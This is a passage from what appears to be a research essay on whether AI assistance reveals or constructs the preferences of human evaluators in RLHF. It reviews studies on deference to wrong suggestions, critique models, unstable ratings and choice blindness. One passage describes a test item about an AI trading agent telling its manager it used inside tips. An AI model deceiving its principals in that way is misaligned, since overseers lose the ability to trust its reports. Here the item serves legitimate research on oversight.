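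Other evidence suggests that the help did more than teach the annotators. The highlights and the lines of text contained the same suggestions, so they should have taught equally well, yet full agreement with GPT-4 was highest with the highlights. Each annotator also answered two questions testing basic understanding. About 12 per cent of answers were wrong, with no significant difference between annotators with and without help. But the questions came from cases on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed, so they were too easy to show whether anyone had learned to handle the difficult themes. The rise in confidence does not show this either. Hoeffler and Ariely's students also became surer of their preferences without becoming more consistent, and people will sometimes sincerely defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

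A newer model than GPT-4 would probably apply the list better, which would make the teaching explanation more plausible. Comparing GPT-4's labels with those of the annotators who saw Llama's suggestions would help test that explanation. If those annotators learned the task from the suggestions, their labels should also be closer to GPT-4's than the unassisted crowd's were. If they merely copied Llama, their agreement with GPT-4 should improve only on labels the two models shared.

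Even with a clear answer, this task would differ from stating a preference. An annotator who ticks "Basing decisions on data" is interpreting what a stranger meant by a quotation and what the community workers meant by the theme, and GPT-4 might be closer to both meanings than the crowd is. When a reader says that draft B is better than draft A, there may be no earlier meaning to recover. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that suggestions change verdicts on questions open to judgement, but much weaker evidence that they create preferences. Each annotator also worked either with suggestions or without them, so there were no earlier verdicts to compare, and an experiment that would show individuals changing their minds, and perhaps changing back, is still missing.

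### The same habit with a right answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States a factual task that did not depend on preferences. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the person had to judge correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from staff travel.) The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Experts had already established the right answers.

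The share of errors people caught depended on what they had to do to check them. They caught 82 per cent of errors in which digits were wrong and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to apply the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. For one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it.

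About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers could recognise this effect of attitude as a bias because they knew the correct figures. With quotations or novels, they could not tell whether a verdict reflected trust in the assistant or the evaluator's taste.

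People also rejected fewer figures when each rejection required the extra effort of typing in the correct one, though overall accuracy differed by only two points. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. These participants therefore showed no sign of the lasting influence that Ariely and colleagues found for first prices. This may be because participants could check each table afresh, while people pricing an unfamiliar noise have no correct answer to check against.

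Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions improved accuracy. It does show that people accept wrong suggestions in a task that doesn't involve forming a preference. Some of the movement in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been ordinary deference, rather than people correcting mistakes or forming new preferences.

### Critiques as the best case

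A critique points out a particular flaw that the evaluator can check, so critiques are the kind of help most likely to serve a standard the evaluator already has. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their models answered questions about passages of text, and people then looked for flaws in the answers, alone or with a model's list of criticisms. With the list, people found about 50 per cent more flaws. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading answers, assisted evaluators found the planted flaw 50 per cent more often.

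Critiques are a strong case of AI assistance revealing preferences that evaluators already hold. In one example, a model was asked to summarize a story's setting and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so an evaluator can quickly confirm the criticism, and almost anyone who asks about the setting would want to know this. The evaluator's standard and the text together determine the verdict, and the assistant only draws attention to the text.

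Some criticisms in such a list will be less clear-cut, and the list affects which flaws people consider. Saunders and colleagues found that assisted evaluators took most of the flaws they reported directly from the model, about as many as unassisted evaluators found on their own. If the total rose by half, the assisted evaluators added only about half as many flaws of their own as the unassisted ones did. They might have found some of the listed flaws anyway. But if they searched less hard themselves, their verdicts would depend more on the model's criticisms and less on flaws that only they would have found.

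Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe the tasks in this work as simple compared with problems that demand expert knowledge. They also note that most later research on AI-assisted oversight has tested whether judges reach the right yes-or-no verdict, and much less often whether they find the real fault. An evaluator can correctly reject a faulty argument because of a flaw it does not contain. If evaluators pick up such mistaken reasons from the assistant, their verdicts may be right on the test items but wrong on others.

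Finding more flaws also does not determine how much each one should count in the verdict. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code, where most faults are matters of fact. Jain and colleagues call the result promising but mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention the project's finding that more thorough critics tend to report more problems that do not exist. So the early results gave good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but much less evidence that the person's final judgement adds to the critic's work.

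### When the assistant is wrong

With reference answers, researchers can compare how people did on items the assistant got right and items it got wrong. If the help corrects people's beliefs, their verdicts should improve when the assistant is right and get no worse when it is wrong. People who defer to the assistant will also improve when it is right, but they will do worse when it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues ran this comparison on 280 sentences whose accuracy their fact-checking model had been unsure about. The model judged 60 per cent of them correctly, and unassisted people 69 per cent. Nine other groups of around 70 people each saw different parts of the model's work. The group that saw only the model's search results and selected quotations scored 73 per cent. On sentences the model had judged correctly, this group scored 79 per cent, against 71 per cent for unassisted people. On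 sentences the model had judged wrongly, the group scored 64 per cent against 62, a difference that could be chance. This is close to what correction should look like, because the evidence helped people without drawing them into the model's mistakes.

People who saw the model's reasoning and its labels were even more accurate when the model was right, at 86 per cent, but significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that the help had made people's verdicts follow the model's.

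The benefit of evidence disappeared as people gained practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the model's complete reasoning, labels and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. People had apparently learned through practice to do what they had previously needed the evidence for. If so, the help had been correcting their mistakes about facts, since practice at fact-checking would not change what makes a sentence true.

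Shi and colleagues found the deferential pattern across a much wider range of tasks. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets, on matters such as whether an AI system was lying and whether a household robot should refuse a task. Groups of three unassisted raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time by majority vote, compared with 61.7 per cent for those who chose from a model's candidate answers and 64.5 per cent for those whose task a model had divided into parts. Although these averages differ little, accuracy fell sharply on items that the assisting model got wrong when working alone. On those items, it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with candidate answers and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with divided tasks. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points respectively.

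Listing several candidate answers did little to protect raters from the model's mistakes, although the answers appeared in random order and nothing showed which one the model favoured. On the dataset about deception, when the model's favourite was wrong and a correct answer was on the list, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked from the list chose the correct one. In one case, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had received inside tips and had considered them in its decision. The three unassisted raters correctly judged that the message was not deceptive. All three raters who saw candidate answers judged that it was, but they were less confident on average, so they appear to have deferred to the model while doubting it.

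These comparisons are weaker than those in a randomised experiment because Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also found two mistakes in their early analysis. On one dataset, the help looked harmful because the unassisted group had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On another, the help looked better than it was because their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers, which people had typed in an unexpected format. They corrected both, but either mistake could easily go unnoticed in a study of preferences, where there is no answer key to check the results against.

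### Judging what someone else preferred

One of Shi and colleagues' datasets does concern preferences. People had talked with an AI system, seen pairs of replies and recorded which reply they preferred. Shi and colleagues showed the same pairs to their own raters, without the earlier conversation, and counted a rater's choice as correct if it matched the original user's.

On the 412 test items, unassisted raters agreed with the user 46 per cent of the time, raters shown candidate answers 50 per cent, and raters given the divided task 45 per cent. If the users always preferred one of the two replies, a coin toss would match their choice about half the time. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so neither kind of help clearly brought raters closer to the user. But the help did influence individual choices. When the model favoured the reply that the user had liked less,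 only 16 per cent of raters who picked one of its candidates chose the reply the user had preferred.

In one pair of replies, a user had asked whether any studies had found bad effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but reply A ended by asking whether they resembled what the user had seen in a film, while reply B had a general introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred A. The assistant divided the decision into small questions and answered them itself, reporting that A contained an irrelevant or invented reference and that B was better. All three raters who saw this chose B. The film had quite possibly come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the assistant could see. If so, the assistant gave the raters a false belief about the reply, and they may have been judging by the same standard as the user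 and the unassisted raters.

In another pair, a user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. Reply A discussed the worry and asked the user a question, while reply B opened by assuring the user that many people shared the concern. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred A. The assistant first asked which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation of the user's concern" and answered B. All three raters who worked through its questions chose B. Their choice is harder to explain as a mistake of fact, because the assistant told them nothing false about B. It introduced a criterion and judged B better on it, and the raters' overall verdict followed.

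Of the results from these experiments, this example comes closest to showing that assistance creates preferences. But it involves only a handful of people, and Shi and colleagues picked it from the items with the largest effects to illustrate how help can steer raters. The raters who chose B might also have thought empathy was important all along and needed only a reminder.

The dataset also bears on whose preference an assisted verdict should report. Paid raters often judge on behalf of users, and their own tastes then matter only as a guide to what the users want. On pairs whose replies were nearly identical, unassisted raters matched the user more often than the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Among cases where the two disagreed and one of them matched the user, the raters did so 42 times and the model 25 times. On the other pairs, the model matched the user in 75 such cases and the raters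 in 28. An assistant could therefore bring a rater's verdict closer to the user's preference by drawing it away from the rater's own taste.

### A known goal with different verdicts

Researchers can separate what people want from how they express it by giving them a goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a simple delivery game. They taught participants that a vehicle moving on a grid lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin collected and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Because the researchers had set the scoring rule, they could check how closely people's choices followed it.

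The same reward can lead people to prefer different clips, depending on whether they judge a clip by the points earned in it (partial return) or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible (regret). Suppose a vehicle starts six moves from its destination, loses a point for each move, and gains one point for each coin and 50 for arriving. In one clip it makes three moves straight towards the destination and loses three points. In the other it makes three moves in the wrong direction but picks up two coins, so it loses only one point. The second clip has the higher partial return. But the first vehicle can still finish with 44 points, while the second is now nine moves away and can finish with at most 40, so the first clip has the lower regret. A reward model has to assume that people use one measure or the other.

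Showing participants one of these measures beside each clip shifted their choices towards it, although nobody told them to use it. The effects were statistically significant for both measures, with around 40 people in each condition. Models trained on these choices learned the assigned reward better when people had seen the measure that the training method assumed.

This experiment shows that information on a screen can change people's verdicts while their goal stays the same. In this case, influence also improved measurement. An assistant that encourages people to apply their goals in the way the training method expects may make those goals easier to recover. Both results depend on the researchers knowing the goal, and developers who collect real preferences do not know it.

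The researchers also trained people to judge the clips by either partial return or regret, with ten people in each condition. Both kinds of training made choices more consistent with the measure taught, but only regret training produced better models. Models from people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly. More consistent choices therefore did not always lead to a better estimate of what people were aiming for, even with the goal fixed. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings and for some of the measures.

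The researchers gave the participants in this study a goal. To the extent that participants adopted it, their preference therefore stayed constant while their verdicts changed, and the change neither corrected a factual mistake about the clips nor created a new preference. The study cannot show how people behave when the interface affects the goal itself, since participants had no reason to revise the value of a coin.

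### Criteria that change during grading

People who judge outputs for their own purposes can revise what counts as good, and some do so while judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professionals who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to check whether a model had correctly extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which users could edit, delete or add to. Users then marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool used these marks to choose automatic tests for each criterion.

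The researchers found that people needed criteria in order to grade, but that grading changed the criteria, which they call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants both added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output and changed the meaning of criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs mixed proper nouns with other words, both wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns.

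Adding a criterion fits the idea of a dormant preference quite well. A person who has never seen a mistake has no reason to list it in advance but may reject it immediately on seeing it, just as a reader may reject a novel on learning that it contains a torture scene. One participant, who was unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

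Relaxing "all" to "most" is better evidence for construction. The participants adjusted their standard to fit what this model tended to produce, without learning anything new about what a proper noun is. They may have realised that the original rule was stricter than they had ever needed, which would make the change a correction. But if another model had produced only proper nouns, they would have had no reason to relax the rule. The standard that developers recorded as the user's intent would then depend on which model the user was judging.

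One participant sometimes marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. This resembles how Ariely and colleagues' students treated an arbitrary first price as a precedent. A reward model trained on these marks would learn a consistent rule that the participant no longer believed in.

EvalGen's suggestions had a less obvious effect. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said that the tool helped with "writer's block". This could mean that the tool put into words what people already wanted, but people who have not yet settled on any criteria may also recognise a sensible list as their own. Participants usually removed some suggestions and added one or two of their own, so they had at least some standards that the tool had not supplied. The researchers found a similar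 sign when they compared EvalGen with a fully automatic program on Amazon product descriptions. The program produced nine tests, some of them unrealistic, such as one that searched for a few fixed negative phrases, and together they caught 49 per cent of the bad descriptions. With criteria that people had chosen, EvalGen caught 73 per cent using only four tests.

The study was small, and its participants worked on someone else's task for at most 40 minutes. It had no group that graded without suggestions, so it cannot separate the effect of EvalGen's criteria from the effect of looking at more outputs. The criteria might have settled with more time, as Hoeffler and Ariely's students became more consistent over repeated choices. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria changed in response to the particular outputs people saw, and a new version of the model would bring new outputs.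 They compare this to judges refining a legal standard as new cases arrive, and ask whether there is a fixed set of correct labels for evaluation tools to elicit.

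## Whether unassisted verdicts express preferences

Shankar and colleagues' participants revised their criteria while they graded, and people who grade without an assistant may do the same. This makes comparisons between assisted and unassisted evaluators harder to interpret on matters of taste, where researchers have no reference answers and only the unassisted verdicts as a baseline. A gap between the two sets of verdicts shows that assistance distorted people's preferences only if the unassisted verdicts expressed preferences.

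Suppose 100 people compare two drafts of a fantasy novel without help. Forty have a preference, 28 for draft A and 12 for draft B. The other 60 have none, but the form requires an answer, so they choose at random and split evenly. Draft A gets 58 votes. Another 100 people with the same mix of preferences see an assistant's suggestion that B is better. The 40 with preferences ignore it and the 60 without accept it, so A gets 28 votes. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's score goes from 0.32 above B's to 0.94 below it, although nobody gave up a preference. If all 100 people had held firm preferences, the same 30-vote drop would mean that at least 30 of them had recorded something other than what they preferred, or had come to prefer something else.

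The assisted verdicts in this example are no better than the unassisted ones as a record of what people want. The assistant has replaced 60 coin tosses with 60 copies of its own suggestion, which do more harm because they all favour the same draft. But the 58 unassisted votes for A are not an accurate count of preferences either, since only 28 of them came from people who preferred A.

### Answers without opinions

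Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In the late 1950s, interviewers put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times, usually about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on successive occasions. Ten in 20 would have done so by guessing. If a share *h* of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

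$$h + \frac{1-h}{2}$$

which comes to 13 in 20 when *h* is 0.3. On this simple model, seven people in ten had no opinion on the question. Their answers are non-attitudes.

Smith's (1981) review of the debate, *Nonattitudes*, explains how Converse tested a model of this kind. If nobody's real opinion ever changes, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so their answers in the second interview should not predict their answers in the third. The model predicted the correlations almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and came close on the others. Converse also thought that few people had really changed their minds, because answers four years apart typically agreed as well as answers two years apart. If opinions had been gradually shifting, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

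Other political scientists who reanalysed the interviews blamed the questions. Someone with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently on different days because neither answer quite fits. Smith thinks both sides divided people into categories too sharply, and that people range from not knowing what a question refers to, to having weak or confused opinions, to having firm ones. Some people also understand a question they have never considered and form a sincere opinion when asked. Their answers are constructed preferences, but Converse apparently counted them as non-attitudes. Smith finds it less clear whether Converse's term also covered people who already had weak or confused views.

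Surveys give more direct evidence that people answer without having an opinion. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an answer, the share of people choosing it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey that asked people how conservative or liberal they were, the share rose from 4.7 to 22.4 per cent. If an annotation form requires every annotator to lean towards one of the answers, its results don't distinguish these people from those who have an opinion.

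Converse found that the stability of people's answers also depended on the subject. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than opinions on any policy, and opinions on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing were the least stable. *Belief Systems Today*, a later assessment of Converse's legacy, accepts that non-attitudes matter but argues that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes people hold with conviction. Comparing two written answers is more concrete than judging federal housing policy, so Converse's figures don't necessarily apply to AI evaluation.

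### The same reply, rated twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should find out whether verdicts express preferences before working out how to combine the verdicts. They distinguish four kinds of response, which are non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (which arise when someone misreads the reply or the task) and genuine preferences (which may still be unsettled).

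One proposed test of whether unassisted verdicts express preferences is whether a person answers consistently when the same item comes up again later, when its wording changes but its meaning does not, when two options appear in reverse order, and when different items involve the same value. Repeating an item mainly exposes non-attitudes (answers from people who hold no real opinion), and rewording it mainly exposes constructed preferences (ones formed while answering). None of these checks can detect that two people are applying different standards if each applies their own consistently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass them all, and so will one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

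Few datasets contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two in which people had scored similar ones. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

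Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves about the same thing. In PRISM, the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and people may reasonably give different scores to different replies. The rate was about 55 per cent in a check on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, so it also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected people to score the two requests differently in four of them.

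The other three pairs in PluriHarms are a fairer test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to have the same meaning. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. Large gaps occurred 5 per cent of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and 24 per cent of the time for two requests for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person scored the first reactor request 100 for harm and the second 0.

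Ghafouri and colleagues treat that person's scores as a constructed preference that changed with the wording. But the second request referred to maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors might take it for ordinary engineering. If so, this person had a stable view about dangerous requests but wrongly believed this one was harmless, much like the programmer who approved code without seeing the bug.

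For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the PRISM cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these 44 cases by hand.

| Kind of response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
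| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 per cent of the cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected those cases for inconsistency. The 25 are under 4 per cent of the 683 similar pairs, so they don't show that most feedback is empty. The true share of non-attitudes could be higher, because someone with no preference may happen to give similar scores twice. The researchers say they cannot estimate that share from these data.

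The researchers also classified the responses themselves. They called a response a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference behind it, so their finding that every inconsistent score for a greeting was a non-attitude partly reflects their own rule. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. The person who scored the reply to "Hello" may have thought it adequate each time but had no rule for whether "adequate" means 50 or 100. Asking people to choose between two replies would avoid that problem, but if both replies were adequate greetings, the choice would probably express no preference.

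### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the labels that developers would use. They first had language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person *a* and theme *t* they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores, drawn at random}}$$

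A ratio of 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. An appendix gives counts for panels of five drawn at random. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed 17 labels and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. The appendix does not connect these counts to the 18.6 per cent.

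These results show that the choice of annotators can change the labels. They are weaker evidence that the people left out had no preferences, because the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose one person scores five requests about privacy at 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90, and another scores all five at 90. The first person's scores vary more within the theme, but that person may be better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, so their scores were more orderly than random grouping would produce. The researchers leave open whether filtering people in this way would improve a reward model.

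They also consider the objection that inconsistent annotators were just not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and vary with the wording and type of content. This makes general carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out brief lapses. Even conscientious people are most likely to stop reading closely when they reach a routine exchange of greetings, so lapses would also vary with the type of content.

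Another objection is that developers can treat inconsistency as ordinary noise, perhaps with a statistical model that allows some annotators to be less reliable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. Someone who chooses A 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference for A, and training on that can be defensible. But they argue that a single noise term cannot distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording. They add that the noise in PluriHarms was not symmetrical, since the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. This last point relies on the variance ratio, so it has the same weakness.

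The objection is strongest where answers are truly random. If people without preferences split evenly between two replies, neither reply gains a lead, which is the right result. But if something makes them lean the same way, such as a longer reply, a reassuring word or an assistant's suggestion, their answers may produce a clear winner where they would have cancelled out in the unassisted baseline.

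Disagreement between evaluators does not show that any of them lacks a preference. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies about mental health. Their scores agreed poorly, and agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their scores by a coherent approach to treatment. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third emphasised the patient's culture. Averaging their scores would give a figure that none of them endorsed, although each had a firm view.

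### Comparing answers on another day

Developers mostly train models on choices between two replies, and a few recent studies have checked how stable these choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, so their own tastes were the right standard. One reply in each pair was written with access to personal information about the user. Three days later, ten of these people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent).

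That is barely more stable than the policy opinions in Converse's interviews, which were two years apart. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because these participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a change. People favoured the same reply again 74 per cent of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59 per cent of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Guessing would have produced between 40 and 50 per cent, depending on how often the guesser chose "about the same". The results are rough, because they come from ten people and 75 comparisons, but the difference led the researchers to use only the "much better" verdicts for their reward model.

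Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of asking for a preference. Thirty-three people on a graduate computing course scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same replies in pairs. The two methods gave the same result 60 per cent of the time. The mismatches resemble the preference reversals in the gambling studies, but most were mild. In 28 per cent of cases, a person had a preference under one method and none under the other. In only 12 per cent did a person score one reply higher but choose the other.

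These results suggest that unassisted verdicts more often express weak preferences than no preference at all. An evaluator who thinks two replies are nearly equal may call them equal one day and choose the slightly longer one on another. An assistant could easily sway such a person either way without overriding anything they care much about.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People objected to only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Many of those who did not object gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. This was the first report of choice blindness.

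*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to AI evaluation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply labelled as their choice and were asked why it was better. On four of these pages, the reply was the one they had rejected. Participants said that the reply was not the one they had chosen in only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent passed without objection, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

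One pair of replies explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this reply for "specific and accurate information" about the object's brightness.

Wu also had language models sort the 200 explanations by which reply they described, then checked the results by hand. Only 42 described the swapped reply, as the explanation about Lucifer did, while 69 described the reply the participant had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to match to either, and the remaining 18 were the objections. The participants who described their original choice had apparently remembered what they liked, even though they did not say that the page was wrong. This is some evidence that their first verdicts had reasons behind them.

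People may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. The page presented a reply as the one they had selected, without the labels A and B or the other reply, so they had little reason to trust their memory over the screen. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once and, after the researchers told them about the trick, correctly identified 84 per cent. Nine of the ten people who had said nothing during the experiment explained that they had taken the swaps to be part of it. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped photographs, a sign of surprise, even when they did not report the swaps.

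People notice swaps without reporting them less often with some materials than with others. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces with 23 other participants, people reported a similar share of swaps immediately but later identified only 43 per cent, so they probably missed or forgot more of them. In an earlier computerised study of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people reported 17 per cent of swaps at the time, but three-quarters of the participants had mentioned a problem by the end. In Wu's study, nine participants who had never objected also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

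The measured rate of noticing also depends on how researchers count. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as noticing, while Wu required an explicit objection. If all 69 explanations that drew on the original reply met the looser standard, Wu's participants would have noticed 87 of the 200 swaps, or 44 per cent. The 91 per cent is therefore better understood as the share of swaps people did not object to than as the share they did not notice.

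Wu argues that this distinction makes no difference to training, because an evaluator who notices a changed label but says nothing leaves the same wrong label in the data as one who doesn't notice. That holds only if something changes labels after people choose them, and in ordinary annotation the platform stores the evaluator's original choice. The experiment shows that a person's willingness to accept and defend a label is poor evidence that they chose it, but it does not show that their original choice was wrong or expressed no preference. The first finding matters more for assisted evaluation, where a person may confirm a verdict that an assistant has filled in and then write a sensible reason for it.

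Bad labels are also hard to spot in the finished model. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a training set at random, one reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30 per cent reversed it fell by 4.5. If a share *p* of people prefer reply A and a share *s* of all labels are reversed, A's recorded share becomes

$$p(1-2s) + s$$

With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.3, A still wins 62 per cent of the time, so the model ranks the replies correctly, but A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.49. Accuracy measures only which reply ranks higher, so it misses most of this distortion.

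### When the difference is plain

Ghafouri and colleagues say that many comparisons, particularly those in which one reply is clearly better, are likely to rest on stable preferences, and that the problem lies mainly with ambiguous, unfamiliar or value-laden questions. The other evidence is mostly consistent with this. People repeated their "much better" verdicts more often than their "slightly better" ones. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in a choice were more likely to report a swap, and they reported more swaps of faces when the two faces differed more in attractiveness. People's judgements are also steady when the criterion is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators' scores for how similar two replies were remained highly stable after a long delay, even with the replies in reverse order.

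The unassisted baseline deserves some trust when nearly everyone agrees. If nearly everyone prefers a reply that answers the question to one that repeats it, and an assistant's comments reverse that majority, the comments have probably led people away from what they want. The same reversal between two competent replies about a controversial celebrity would be much weaker evidence of distortion. But close comparisons seem to matter a great deal in training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs that a reward model separated least clearly, the model lost nearly all its signal, whereas reversing the 30 per cent it separated most clearly left the signal largely intact.

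A difference also has to be plain to the person judging. The programmer who missed the bug firmly preferred working code, but the unassisted verdict went against that preference. In such cases, the assisted verdict is the better baseline.

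## Tests that could separate revealing from constructing

Either the assisted or the unassisted verdict can be the better baseline, depending on the case, so comparing the two cannot show which reflects what the evaluator wants. Researchers can instead vary the assistant as one of the conditions under which a person chooses and see which verdicts stay the same. Earlier tests did something similar without an assistant. The 1990 study of preference reversals used extra choices to find which answer was inconsistent with the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in ratings people had already given.

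### Choices that survive a change of conditions

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a choice by two things, the set of options *S* and the frame *f*. A frame is information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot or a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue. Working independently, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed almost the same framework and used it to define when one option is better for a person than another:

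$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(S,f)\ \text{ for every admissible } (S,f) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available}$$

Here $C(S,f)$ contains the options the person is willing to choose from *S* under condition *f*. The rule ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If a reader picks draft X after one assistant has criticised Y, and would still pick X if another assistant had criticised X, the rule ranks X above Y. If the reader rejects whichever draft the assistant criticises, the rule ranks neither above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel are content to "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They prove that the ranking has no cycles, so nobody who follows it can become a money pump.

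They do not claim that the rule uncovers a preference behind the choices. They respect choices for being choices, and leave open whether people have true preferences at all. Using the rule as evidence of what a reader wants therefore goes further than they do. At most, the rule could show that a verdict reveals a preference in the weak sense, meaning that the person's dispositions and the facts had already settled it, because a person might construct the same preference afresh under every condition.

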